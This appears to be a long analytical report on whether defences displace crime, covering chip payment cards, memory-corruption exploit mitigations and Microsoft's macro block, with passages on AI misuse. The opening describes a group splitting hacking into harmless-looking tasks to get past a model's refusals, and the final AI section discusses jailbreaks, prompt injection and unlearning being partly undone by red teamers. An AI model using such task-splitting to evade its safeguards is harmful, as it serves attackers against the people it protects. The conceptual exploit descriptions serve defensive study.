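People who misuse AI range from the curious to organised groups. The state-sponsored group that split its hacking into harmless-looking tasks for Claude was as persistent as Enders's model would predict. A casual user is more like the shoplifter, and many probably give up after a refusal. But criminologists expect offenders to be less likely to move to more distant places, because unfamiliar places take effort to learn and carry unknown risks. A second chatbot works much like the first, so even a weakly motivated user may try it.

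## Chip payment cards and online fraud

Banks count fraud both on the card payments that chips protect and on online payments, the main alternative, so card fraud provides a better record of displacement than most crimes do. After banks put chips in cards, counterfeiting fell and online fraud rose in several countries. Many observers concluded that the chips had moved the fraud online, but American data published since then make that less certain.

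### What a chip protects

The magnetic stripe on a card holds fixed data, so a thief's device can read the same data that a shop's terminal reads at every purchase. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, Britain's banking trade body, thieves attach a hidden reader to a cash machine and film customers entering their PINs. They then copy the data onto a fake card and withdraw money abroad, at machines that don't yet read chips.

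A chip holds a secret key that never leaves the card. In simplified form, it calculates a new code for each payment:

code = F(key, amount, payment counter, random number from the terminal).

F is an encryption function. The bank that issued the card repeats the calculation and approves the payment only if the two codes match. A thief who records one payment gets a code that won't work for the next, because the counter and the random number will have changed.

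The chip is not used when a customer types a card number into a website. The shop receives only the number, the expiry date and the three-digit security code, which stay the same for every purchase. Anyone who steals them can use them on a site that asks for nothing more. Statistics on this kind of fraud usually include fraud on telephone and mail orders too.

A PIN deals with a different problem, theft of the card itself. Britain introduced chips and PINs in shops together, but American credit cards got chips without PINs.

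### Making shops pay for old terminals

Chips are of little use until shops have terminals that read them. In some countries governments pushed for the change, but in the United States the card networks did so by changing who pays for fraud. They announced in 2011 and 2012 that, from 1 October 2015, a shop without a chip terminal would bear the loss if someone used a counterfeit of a chip card there. Until then the bank that issued the card had generally borne the loss, and it still did if both the bank and the shop had adopted chips or neither had. Petrol stations had until October 2020.

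The Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* calls this liability shift a strong incentive for shops and banks to adopt EMV, the international chip card standard. The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, reports that the share of in-person credit and debit payments made with chips rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022.

### The common account

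Before the United States switched to chip cards, Sullivan (2013) warned in *The U.S. adoption of computer-chip payment cards* that fraud in other countries had moved to payments with weaker security. Douglas King of the Atlanta Fed reached a similar view in a 2012 paper and later updated it with figures from three countries. King (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*, found that chips had greatly reduced counterfeiting in Britain, where counterfeit losses fell to £47.6 million by 2010 and £24.2 million by 2017. But total card fraud there rose by 55% between 2010 and 2017, to £566 million, £409 million of which was online.

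Card spending grew as well. Fraud took about £7.40 of every £10,000 spent on British cards in 2010 and £7.00 in 2017. King gives both displacement and the growth of online shopping as reasons for the rise in online fraud.

In Australia, banks began issuing chip cards in 2008 and the card networks shifted liability in 2013 and 2014. Online fraud rose sharply in 2014, and by 2017 it had passed A$476 million, or 85% of all card fraud. But counterfeiting also rose after the liability shifts, because cash machines didn't have to read chips until the end of 2016. Some counterfeiters probably moved from shops to cash machines, which gave them less reason to turn to online fraud.

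The common account, that chip cards push fraud online, fits France less well. The Kansas City Fed reports that online fraud rose there after banks adopted the EMV standard in the early to mid-2000s. But according to King, every French bank was issuing chip cards by 1994, so the new standard replaced one kind of chip with another. The growth of online shopping may explain the rise in fraud at least as well as the new chips do.

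### A rise that began before the chips

If a defence causes a rise elsewhere, the rise should begin or speed up after the defence arrives. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, checked this for American non-prepaid debit cards. She divided the value of online fraud by the value of online payments. The table shows how that rate changed on the large networks and on smaller ones that grew out of cash-machine networks and traditionally require a PIN.

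| Period | Visa, Mastercard and Discover | Smaller networks such as Star, NYCE and Pulse |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, before the liability shift | up 2.6 basis points (14.3 to 16.9) | up 6.4 basis points (2.1 to 8.5) |
| 2015–2017 | up less than 2 | up less than 3 |
| 2017–2019 | up slightly more than 2 | down |

On both kinds of network, the online fraud rate rose fastest before chip cards arrived. At their earlier pace, the large networks would have reached 19.5 basis points in 2017, but the actual figure was below 18.9. Someone who looked only at the years after 2015 could easily have blamed the chips for the whole rise in online fraud.

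The earlier trend, though, rests on a single two-year change. Adding up the losses of banks, shops and cardholders gives a rate of about 14.4 basis points for 2011, so the rate on the large networks hardly changed between 2011 and 2013. Thieves had little reason to move online early in anticipation of chips while stripes still handled over 95% of in-person payments. A more serious problem is that shops adopted chips gradually, so some fraud could have moved online well after 2017.

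Hayashi's figures also leave out credit cards. King reports that across all American cards, the in-person fraud rate fell from 12.2 to 9.3 basis points between 2015 and 2016, while the remote rate rose from 15.5 to 18.7. This fits the common account, and credit-card thieves may have moved online even though debit-card thieves did not. But we can't tell from two adjacent years whether the remote rate was already rising. The American evidence is consistent with some displacement, but it doesn't support the claim that chips caused most of the rise in online fraud.

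### The rate and the total

The total amount stolen is a poor guide to displacement because it equals

online spending × online fraud rate.

Online debit spending on the large networks grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021. If the fraud rate had stayed at its 2011 level of 14.3 basis points, online fraud would have risen from about $515 million to about $2.6 billion, even if no thieves had switched from counterfeiting cards. The rate did rise, to about 21 basis points in 2019, but that was less than one and a half times its 2011 level, while spending grew fivefold.

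A fivefold rise in fraud is a real loss to the people whose money is taken, even if the chips did not cause it. The total shows how large the problem has become, but the rate is better for judging whether each online payment has become riskier.

### Why American thieves may have stayed where they were

The Kansas City Fed suggests that online fraud did not surge partly because criminals could still use counterfeit cards in person. American chip cards still had magnetic stripes, and a terminal that can't read a chip may accept the stripe instead, so criminals make counterfeit cards with deliberately damaged chips. On the large networks, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 basis points of in-person spending in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, then rose to 9.1 in 2021. The rate in Australia and France that year was about 0.1 basis points.

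Thieves could also easily use stolen cards without a PIN. The large networks dropped even the signature requirement in 2018, and fraud with lost or stolen cards almost tripled between 2015 and 2021, from 1.6 to 4.5 basis points. If this explanation is right, we can learn little from the American case about what thieves do when a defence works, because the chips left much of the original route open.

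The other suggested reason is that online payments in the United States already had defences. Many countries introduced chips in the early 2000s, when online sales were too small to justify much spending on security. By 2015 American banks and shops had been handling large online sales for years and had tools to detect fraud. The American online fraud rate was lower than the Australian and French rates until very recently.

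If the first explanation is right, a better American chip system might have pushed more fraud online. If the second is right, defenders can limit displacement by strengthening the likely alternative routes beforehand, even when the original route closes. The data can't separate the two explanations, because the conditions behind both were present in the United States at the same time.

In February 2026 the Kansas City Fed published figures for 2023. On the large networks, in-person fraud had fallen by 0.7 basis points since 2021, to 14.2, while online fraud had risen by a little over one basis point. Displacement would produce that pattern, but the changes are small. On the smaller networks, online fraud rose by more than 10 basis points and overtook the rate on the large networks for the first time. In-person fraud rose there too, so a switch from in-person to online fraud can't be the main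 cause. The smaller networks handled only 5% of online debit spending, which limits the effect of their increase on the total.

### Defending online payments in turn

Australia and France later strengthened the security of online payments. France promoted 3D Secure, a system that asks customers for extra proof of identity, such as a one-time passcode sent to their phone. By 2019 it covered 98% of French cardholders and 75% of online shops. Fraud in online payments to French shops fell from 31.4 basis points in 2015 to 20.1 in 2019, according to the Kansas City Fed.

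Australia set limits on online fraud in July 2019. Shops whose fraud repeatedly exceeds both 20 basis points and A$50,000 a quarter must introduce stronger identity checks, and card issuers face a limit of 15 basis points. The online fraud rate on Australian cards fell from 23.9 basis points in 2018 to 17.1 in 2019. Australian Payments Network's *Australian Payment Fraud 2020* (2020) reports that card counterfeiting also fell in 2019, so thieves did not simply return to copying cards.

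The fraud rate at Australian shops peaked in 2017, two years before the new rules, so the rules can't have started the decline. Hayashi also credits greater awareness of fraud, after the central bank urged the industry to act in 2018. The rules may have helped to keep fraud down in 2020. Australian Payments Network's *Australian Payment Fraud 2021* (2021) reports that online card fraud rose by 3.8% that year, while online retail spending grew by an estimated 44%. If online card spending grew as fast as online retail spending, the fraud rate fell by about 28%. But by 2023 the Australian rate was 19.2 basis points, higher than in 2019, so part of the improvement did not last.

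### From stolen cards to persuaded customers

British thieves responded to one-time passcodes by tricking customers into revealing them. UK Finance says the extra checks have still reduced how much thieves take in each case. The average loss in remote card fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, but the number of cases more than doubled, to 3.2 million. Total losses barely changed, falling from £432 million to £424 million.

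Criminals can also bypass the card by persuading the victim to send a bank transfer. The British industry calls this authorised push payment fraud, because the customer approves the payment. Losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576 million, and were 22% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026) reports the trade body's explanation that better security is pushing criminals towards these scams.

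UK Finance has an interest in that explanation, since it wants technology and telecommunications companies to help pay for fraud prevention. Its figures only partly support the explanation. Losses from unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment, fell by £41 million in 2025, while losses from authorised fraud rose by £92 million. Even if the whole £41 million had moved to authorised fraud, it would explain less than half of the rise. Criminals were not abandoning unauthorised fraud either, since the amount they stole this way plus the amount banks blocked grew by about 6%.

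Changes in the mix of scams are better evidence of displacement. In some scams, criminals divert a payment meant for someone else, for example by posing as the victim's bank or solicitor. Banks can catch some of these by checking the recipient's name against the account, but that check does little against a fake seller or investment adviser whom the victim intends to pay. Diverted payments fell from over half of authorised fraud losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025, while losses to fake sellers, fake investments and similar scams rose by 35% in 2025. Some of that rise comes from scams that began in earlier years, because victims of investment scams can take years to realise what happened.

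### Who bore the losses

A defence can also move losses to someone else without reducing them. On the large American networks, in-person debit fraud rose from 10.1 basis points in 2017 to 14.9 in 2021. According to the Kansas City Fed, banks' losses from this fraud fell between 2019 and 2021, to 4.3 basis points, while shops were losing 7.9. A bank that counted only its own losses would have thought chips were working well.

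Shops also bear most online fraud losses in the United States, unless they use 3D Secure, which makes the bank liable. From 2011 to 2021, online fraud losses on the large networks stayed at around 4 basis points for banks but rose from 10.0 to 13.4 basis points for shops. Shops had to pay for chip terminals too, although the terminals did not protect their online sales from fraud.

American cardholders lose less to fraud on the large networks than banks or shops do, but their losses have grown. Cardholders' losses on in-person payments over these networks reached 2.5 basis points in 2021 and rose by another 0.8 by 2023. Hayashi found no change in customer protection rules that would explain the increase up to 2021. Banks may have become stricter about refunds, or customers slower to report fraud, but she says the cause is unknown.

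In Britain, the move towards scams leaves customers bearing more of the losses, even if the total stolen stays the same. Banks refund almost all victims of card fraud, but victims of authorised fraud got back only 61% of their losses in 2025. Since October 2024, the rules have required refunds of up to £85,000 for many of these scams. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) reports that the share returned reached 65% in the first half of 2026. The mandatory scheme does not cover international transfers or transfers within the same bank, and the consumer group Which? (2026) points to sharp growth in scams that use them.

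## Memory-corruption exploits in software

American payment cards kept the magnetic stripe when chips were added, so thieves could go on exploiting it. Software companies have had a similar problem for more than 30 years. Programs written in the languages C and C++ are prone to errors in how they handle memory, which attackers use to take control of computers. For most of that time, companies tried to make the errors harder to exploit, and attackers found a way round each new defence. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) maps these attacks and defences.

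### How too much text can redirect a program

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program reserves for a piece of data, such as 16 characters for a name. In C and C++, the programmer must check that the data fits. If the programmer forgets and someone enters 40 characters, the last 24 overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

The memory just after a buffer may include a return address. When one part of a program calls another, the computer records which instruction to return to afterwards. It stores this address in an area of memory called the stack, close to the buffers of the part that is running. An attacker who overwrites the return address can choose which instruction the computer runs next. In the classic attack, the overlong input also contained the attacker's own instructions, and the new return address pointed to them.

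A buffer overflow is one kind of memory error. Another is use after free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. By then, the memory may hold data from the attacker. Either error can let an attacker change data or read data that should stay hidden.

### Four defences and the ways round them

One early defence puts a secret random number, called a canary, between a function's buffers and its return address. An overflow that reaches the address also changes the canary, which the program checks before the function returns, so attackers could no longer overwrite the address this way unnoticed. But some errors let an attacker write directly to a chosen location without changing the canary. Canaries also don't protect the other stored addresses that determine which code a program runs next.

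Non-executable memory stops the processor from running anything stored in an area that holds data, so attackers can no longer run instructions they supply as input. They can still use the program's own code, by redirecting the program to an existing function or by chaining together short fragments of code. Szekeres and colleagues trace the second method, return-oriented programming, to work that includes a 2007 paper by Hovav Shacham. Large collections of code, such as the standard C library, usually contain enough fragments for any computation.

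To reuse code, an attacker has to know where it is. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) therefore puts the parts of a program in different places each time. Older 32-bit machines had so few possible places that attackers could guess the right one. If there are 65,536 places and the program restarts with the same layout after each wrong guess, an attacker who tries them in turn needs about 33,000 attempts on average. Newer machines have too many places to guess, but an attacker can use a memory error to make the program reveal an address. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that beat both randomisation and non-executable memory this way. Five of the six targets ran scripts supplied by the attacker, which could read the leaked address and build the rest of the attack as they ran.

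Control-flow integrity is designed to work even if attackers know the addresses. Before each jump that an attacker could redirect, the program checks that its source code allows the destination. This rules out most jumps into the middle of existing code. But the check is often approximate. A simple version permits a jump to any function that the program ever calls indirectly, so attackers still have some choice of destination.

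Attackers can also change a program's data without changing the path it follows. If a program records whether the user is an administrator, an attacker who changes that record from "no" to "yes" gains an administrator's powers. Control-flow integrity does not detect this attack because every jump the program makes is still legitimate.

Some of these defences clearly prompted attackers to change method. Assembling an attack from fragments of existing code is laborious, and attackers who could inject their own instructions had little reason to do it. A 2001 article on reusing library functions, in the hacker magazine *Phrack*, was explicitly a case study of PaX, a Linux add-on that made memory non-executable. Control-flow integrity, by contrast, only made an existing alternative more attractive. Researchers described attacks on data alone in 2005, the same year that others proposed control-flow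 integrity and long before it was in wide use.

Full memory safety would stop all of these attacks, but adding it to existing C and C++ programs made them much slower. The table gives the slowdowns that Szekeres and colleagues collected from the developers of each method. Data-flow integrity is a check that each piece of data was last changed by a part of the program that should change it.

| Protection | Average slowdown | Highest slowdown | In wide use by 2013 |
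|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Randomised addresses | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Randomised addresses, including the main program on 32-bit machines | 10% | 26% | No |
| Control-flow integrity | 16% | 45% | No |
| Data-flow integrity | 104% | 155% | No |
| Full memory safety | 116% | 300% | No |

Companies rarely adopted defences that slowed programs by more than about 10%, and the defences fast enough to use all left some attacks possible. The slowdown figures are rough because the developers used different tests.

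### Whether the bypassed defences helped

By 2013, attackers had beaten every defence in wide use. Yet Microsoft's *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited* reports a large fall in exploitation over the preceding years. It covers severe flaws in Microsoft's products that let an attacker run code on someone else's computer, and counts those known to have been exploited. The first figure for 2010 was calculated from the others by subtraction.

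| First known exploit | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Before Microsoft released a fix | 17 | 13 |
| Within 30 days of the fix | 42 | 6 |
| Later | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 70 | 20 |

Microsoft attributes much of the improvement to non-executable memory and randomised addresses, but also mentions that customers were installing updates faster. If these defences made exploitation harder, the counts in all three rows should fall, whereas faster updating mainly makes exploits less useful once a fix exists. Exploits that came after the fix fell by 87%, from 53 to 7, while those that came before it fell by only about a quarter, so faster updating may explain much of the improvement. The pattern could also arise if the people who exploit unknown flaws have larger budgets and are harder to discourage.

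One flaw can affect millions of computers, so the number of exploited flaws does not measure the number of victims. The evidence on victims is more encouraging. Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, reported that attacks on the general public through such flaws had become uncommon. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*, an account of a talk he gave in 2019, notes that worms such as Nimda and Sasser, which spread between computers by themselves, no longer appeared regularly. Many attackers had turned to deceiving users instead, so harm through software flaws probably fell by more than harm overall.

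Memory-safety errors did not become rarer, but the kinds of error changed. The categories in slides by Miller (2020) add up to 128 flaws fixed in 2006 and 670 in 2019, and Microsoft (2019) says that about 70% of its vulnerabilities each year were still memory-safety errors. Stack corruption, which canaries guard against, fell from 31 flaws in 2006 to 11 in 2019. Use after free rose from 10 to a peak of 184 in 2014 and was still at 98 in 2019. According to PortSwigger, flaws exploited soon after a fix were mostly use after free and corruption of the heap, an area of memory outside the stack. Attackers seem to have moved to errors that canaries don't cover, although the numbers also depend on which flaws researchers were looking for.

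In another of Miller's counts, reported in MSPoweruser's *Study*, only 40% of the Windows exploits that attackers used before a fix existed, from 2015 onwards, worked against the latest version of Windows. The newest defences may have stopped the rest, but some attackers may not have tried to beat those defences because so many people still used older versions.

### Prices and the number of flaws per attack

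Microsoft justified its defences on economic grounds. iTnews' *Security bleak for ageing Windows, IE* reports its security team's argument that an exploit is worth developing only if it costs no more than the attacker expects to gain. A defence that can be beaten may therefore still prevent attacks, as in the example of 100 attackers with limited budgets.

Exploit prices are hard to use as a test of the argument, because they rise when exploits become harder to make and also when more buyers want them. Governments could bid up the price of an exploit without any improvement in security. Microsoft said in its account of the 2010–2013 figures that exploits had become more expensive to develop and that undisclosed ones were worth more on the black market, but it gave no prices.

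The number of flaws an attack needs is easier to interpret. *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape* (Miller, 2019) describes a change over 20 years from easily exploited overflows on the stack to expensive chains of several exploits. An attacker may need one flaw to get into a browser, another to escape its sandbox (restrictions that isolate it from the rest of the computer), and a third to take over the operating system.

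A chain costs more to build and also wears out faster, because it breaks when the developer fixes any one of its flaws. Suppose each flaw has a 10% chance of being fixed in any month, independently of the others. An exploit with one flaw lasts 10 months on average, whereas a chain of three lasts

1 / (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 3.7 months.

If each flaw costs the same to find, the chain costs three times as much and lasts just over a third as long, so each month of use costs about eight times as much.

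Many attackers can still share that cost by buying exploit chains from companies that sell surveillance tools, and these customers don't need to find any flaws themselves. In 2025, for the first time in Google's records, such companies accounted for more of the exploitation with a known culprit than traditional state espionage groups did. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of that year, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) say that these companies have given a wider range of customers access to such exploits.

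### From browsers to office equipment

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before the public could get a fix. The annual number of these flaws, called zero-days, had stayed between 60 and 100 for several years, above the level before 2021, so there is no sign of a lasting fall. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, much less than in 2021 and 2022, while products made for organisations reached a record share.

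The usual explanation is that attackers moved from well-defended browsers and phones to less protected business equipment. The table gives separate counts so that this explanation can be tested. The 2023 figures use Google's original total and the share of business products given in ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025). Google later raised the total to 100.

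| Year | All zero-days | Business products | Consumer products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 98 | about 36 (37%) | about 62 |
| 2024 | 78 | 36 (46%) | 42 |
| 2025 | 90 | 43 (48%) | 47 |

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of zero-days found in business products rose by nine percentage points, but only because the number in consumer products fell; the number in business products hardly changed. In 2025, both numbers rose. If attackers had simply switched from consumer to business products, zero-days in business products should have risen as those in consumer products fell, and over these three years that mostly didn't happen. The longer-term move away from browsers may still be partly displacement.

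The details of the attacks are stronger evidence than the totals. About half of the zero-days in business products were in security and networking products, such as the devices that connect an office to the internet. These devices often can't run software that detects intruders. Many had elementary flaws, such as failing to check input, which let attackers take control without having to exploit a memory error, which is difficult. Memory errors made up only about 35% of all zero-days in 2025. An espionage group can get a company's files through such a device just as well as through an employee's browser.

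Surveillance companies have less choice about what to attack, because their customers usually want to spy on a particular person's phone. They kept attacking phones and browsers, and several of the exploit chains found in 2025 used three or more flaws. The number of zero-days can therefore rise because attacks have become harder and need more flaws. Fifteen zero-days in phones are enough for 15 attacks that use one flaw each, but only five that use three.

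Some of these attackers switched to a neighbouring component. Every browser sandbox escape that Charrier and colleagues analysed from 2025 exploited the operating system or the device's hardware and its software, and none relied on a general flaw in the sandbox. In another case, a flaw in a Samsung image library gave attackers access to all the pictures and videos on a phone. The library lacked control-flow integrity and ran inside a service that could already read those files. The attackers accepted less than full control of the phone and needed only one flaw. Google has not confirmed that anyone exploited this flaw before a fix existed, but two related zero-days could be exploited under the same conditions.

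Detection could explain part of these trends, because the counts leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Charrier and colleagues think attackers have become better at hiding, which would lower the browser figures, and that weak monitoring of office equipment makes the figures for that equipment too low as well.

### Removing the errors at the source

The defences so far are mitigations, which leave the memory error in the program but make it harder to exploit. Class elimination means changing the design so that the error can't occur. A memory-safe language does this by stopping a program from reading or writing outside the memory it is allowed to use. Some languages check this while the program runs. Rust, a newer language meant to replace C and C++, also checks much of it beforehand and rejects programs that might use memory they have freed.

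In 2013 Szekeres and colleagues wrote that rewriting existing software in memory-safe languages was unrealistic, because there were billions of lines of C and C++. Google found that it didn't have to rewrite the existing code in Android, its operating system for phones. From about 2019 the Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone.

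This works because old code becomes safer as people find and fix its flaws. Google (2024) treats the lifetime of a flaw as following an exponential distribution. If the average lifetime is L years, the share of flaws that survive for t years is

e^(−t/L).

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, as in Google's simulation, e^(−2) ≈ 14% of them survive for five years. Five-year-old code then has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. A wider study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which reduce the difference to 3.4 times. In either case, most flaws are in recent code, so writing new code in a memory-safe language removes the largest source of them.

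In *Rust in Android* (2025), Vander Stoep, an engineer on the Android team, compares memory-safety vulnerabilities in Rust with those in C and C++. Google had found one potential vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Google's C and C++ code in the past. The Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to search it. But even if it contained 50 such flaws, the rate would be 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

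The single flaw shows that Rust does not completely eliminate memory-corruption bugs. It was a buffer overflow in code marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the language can't fully check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such sections. Google caught the flaw before the public release, and a mitigation in Android's memory allocator would have made it impossible to exploit. Mitigations are therefore still useful, both for bugs in unsafe Rust and for the old C and C++ code.

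Memory-safe languages also avoid many of the drawbacks that held back earlier defences. Google's engineers had to undo medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as comparable changes in C++, and they spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust code. A company that adopts Rust for these reasons also gets the added security.

### Android's count as well as its share

Memory-safety errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. LWN's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13 (Google security blog)* quotes a share of 35% for 2022. The share would also fall if other vulnerabilities multiplied, but the number of memory-safety errors fell too. Google's *Memory safe languages in Android 13* (2022) reports 223 in 2019 and 85 in 2022. For 2024, Google projected 36 from the 27 counted by September. The last two columns of the table follow from these figures.

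| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all | All vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 293 | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% | about 243 | about 158 |
| 2024 | 36 | 24% | about 150 | about 114 |

The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell by 84% in five years, and the total roughly halved. Other vulnerabilities more than doubled by 2022 and then fell back, ending about 60% above their 2019 level. That could look like displacement, with researchers or attackers turning to other flaws as memory errors became scarce. But Android also grew. Google's simulation, based on numbers similar to Android's, has the code doubling every six years. At that rate, growth alone would have raised the other vulnerabilities from 70 to

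70 × 2^(5/6) ≈ 125

by 2024, slightly more than the actual figure. Growth would explain only about a third of the rise to 2022, however, so something else also affected that year. Researchers may have searched harder or reported more. The later fall suggests that it was not a lasting shift to other kinds of flaw.

The change also seems to have reduced total harm. Between 2019 and 2024, the annual number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell by 187, while the number of other vulnerabilities rose by about 44. Total harm would have risen only if the added vulnerabilities were, on average, more than four times as serious as those removed. Memory-safety errors appear to be the more serious kind. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Migrating Android to Memory-Safe Programming Languages*, they made up 86% of Android's critical vulnerabilities in 2022 but only 35% of the total.

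In November 2025 Vander Stoep reported that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time, but did not give the number of vulnerabilities. A share of 20% could mean 30 vulnerabilities out of 150 or 50 out of 250, so we can't tell from the share alone whether the number fell again.

All these figures count flaws that people found and fixed, so they are weak evidence of how many attacks took place. Google's counts of zero-days in phones, including Apple's, show no clear decline, with 17 in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. A class of flaw eliminated from one company's code can remain elsewhere on the phone, because many phones run components that the Android team didn't write, including Samsung's image library and the graphics software in several of the 2025 exploit chains.

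### What an equivalent for language models would need

Miller judges a proposed fix by whether it covers the whole class of bugs, whether developers can enforce and verify it, and how much it gets in their way. A memory-safe language does well on coverage, enforcement and verification because a memory error has an exact definition. A write is either inside the buffer or outside it, whatever the attacker intends. Developers have no comparable definition of a jailbreak, since the same chemistry answer may be harmless for one person and dangerous for another. A jailbroken model is also continuing text, as its developer built it to do. In this respect jailbreaks are more like the logic flaws in office equipment, which Charrier and colleagues say are hard to detect because the software behaves as designed.

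The check would also have to be one that attackers can't influence. An attacker's input can't change the rules of Rust, but a user's prompt can influence a model's refusals, and a learned classifier can misjudge text it has never seen. For prompt injection, some agent designs put the check in ordinary software, much as parameterised queries did for SQL injection. They can do this because the user's instructions and the outside text come from different sources. In a jailbreak, the harmful instructions come from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey.

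A developer could instead try to build a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, so that no prompt could extract it. This would eliminate a class of jailbreaks only if the knowledge were separable from what legitimate users need and the model could not work it out from related facts or learn it from a document the user supplied. Removing knowledge after training has not met this standard so far, since red teamers hired by Li and colleagues recovered some of what RMU was supposed to remove.

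Even if new models could not be jailbroken, old ones would still be in use. Android's old code became safer because programmers kept finding its flaws and Google could send out fixes. Downloaded copies of open-weight models get no such fixes, so their weaknesses would remain.

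## Email attacks after Office macros were blocked

Attackers don't always need a software flaw, because they can often persuade someone to run a malicious program. For years criminals did this by emailing Office documents that contained macros. Security companies tracked known criminal groups before and after Microsoft moved to block these macros in 2022, and saw them switch to other methods within months. Because the companies tracked the same groups throughout, this case has better evidence of displacement among real attackers than the AI cases do. The evidence on whether fewer people became victims is much weaker.

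### What Microsoft changed

A macro is a small program stored inside a document, used for example to unmerge every merged cell in a spreadsheet. Macros can also download and run other software, which made them useful to criminals. Typically, an attacker emailed a document that looked important and urged the reader to click "Enable content", the button that let its macros run. In early 2022, attackers got in through either Word documents with macros or zipped JavaScript files in 82% of the intrusions that the security company Expel classed as preparation for ransomware, according to IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022).

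Windows adds a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, to files that come from the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that Office now blocks macros in files with this label. The new warning has no "Enable content" button, so users who still want the macros have to open the file's properties and tick a box. Organisations could already choose this setting, but it now applies unless they change it.

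Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would block an older kind of macro used only in Excel, and in February 2022 that it would block VBA macros, the main kind. It released the VBA block to preview users in April, temporarily withdrew it after customer feedback, and began the general release on 27 July. Some business customers didn't get it until January 2023.

### From disk images to pasted commands

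The email-security firm Proofpoint counts campaigns, which are groups of related malicious messages that its researchers have analysed by hand. According to Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), the use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly reports that campaigns using VBA macros fell from just under 70 in October to just over 21 in June. Over the same period, campaigns using Windows shortcuts or container files, such as disk images and archives, rose by nearly 175%. Those using shortcuts rose by 1,675%, or almost eighteenfold, from a very small base.

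All of this happened before the general release of the macro block. The early rise still fits displacement, because Microsoft had announced the change in February and criminals had months to prepare. At least ten of the groups that Proofpoint tracks began using shortcut files after the announcement. With payment cards, by contrast, online fraud began rising before chips arrived, which was a reason to doubt that chips had caused the rise.

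The replacements didn't last long either. The table shows what each one avoided and what became of it.

| Method | Defence it avoided | When its use grew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk images | Files inside the image did not carry the internet label | First half of 2022 | Use fell after a Microsoft update in November 2022 |
| Shortcuts | A shortcut contains no macro to block | From February 2022 | Use peaked in June and September 2022 |
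| HTML smuggling, which hides an encoded file in a web page | Filters that look for dangerous attachments | June to October 2022 | Use rose again in February 2023 |
| OneNote documents | The malicious file is embedded in the notes and is not a macro | December 2022 to January 2023 | Microsoft blocked dangerous embedded files by mid-2023 |
| ClickFix pages | The user runs the command, so the email needs no malicious attachment | 2024 and 2025 | Still common in 2026 |

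Attackers could change methods very quickly. Proofpoint (2023) saw six campaigns using OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, in December 2022 and more than 50 in January 2023. After Microsoft restricted embedded files, IBM saw attackers turn to links and to PDF files containing links.

A ClickFix page shows visitors a fake error, often a failed human-verification check, and tells them to fix it by running a command. Halcyon's *Clipboard to Encryption* (2026) says Proofpoint named the technique in June 2024. SC Media reports that Proofpoint found a 400% rise in ClickFix use in the year to May 2025. By then the macro block was almost three years old, so it can be only one of several causes. The later restrictions on disk images and OneNote also gave criminals reasons to stop relying on files.

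The strongest evidence that the macro block displaced attackers comes from individual groups. A group that Proofpoint calls TA570 had used macros almost exclusively. According to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023), it later tried as many as six attack chains in one month. This shows that at least one existing group changed its methods, whereas the overall counts might have looked the same if macro users had quit and newcomers had arrived with other methods.

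### How far to trust the campaign counts

Proofpoint sells protection against these attacks and sees only its own customers' email. It counts campaigns, so an attack of a few messages counts as much as one of many thousands. One large group can also distort the figures. The use of Excel-only macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware ran more campaigns that month, and fell again when the group was less active in April.

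Data from a longer period make it less likely that the fall only reflects which months were compared. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Proofpoint counted almost 700 campaigns using VBA macros in 2021 and nearly as many using Excel-only macros. Use of both fell by about two thirds after the block, and by early 2023 macros had almost disappeared from the data.

Other organisations saw similar changes. The Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Threat Actors Evading MOTW for Malware Delivery* uses incidents and suspicious files from a security centre that serves American state and local governments. Cases involving container files rose by 173% from 2021 to 2022, and those involving containers with shortcuts inside rose by 280%. The Center thought only a small number of attackers had changed method so far. VirusTotal, which analyses suspicious files, found that OneNote was the fastest-growing new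 format for malicious attachments in 2023, while Word and Excel files were becoming less common. These sources confirm the change of method but can't show how many attackers gave up, because attackers who stop sending malware no longer appear in their data.

### What the move cost attackers

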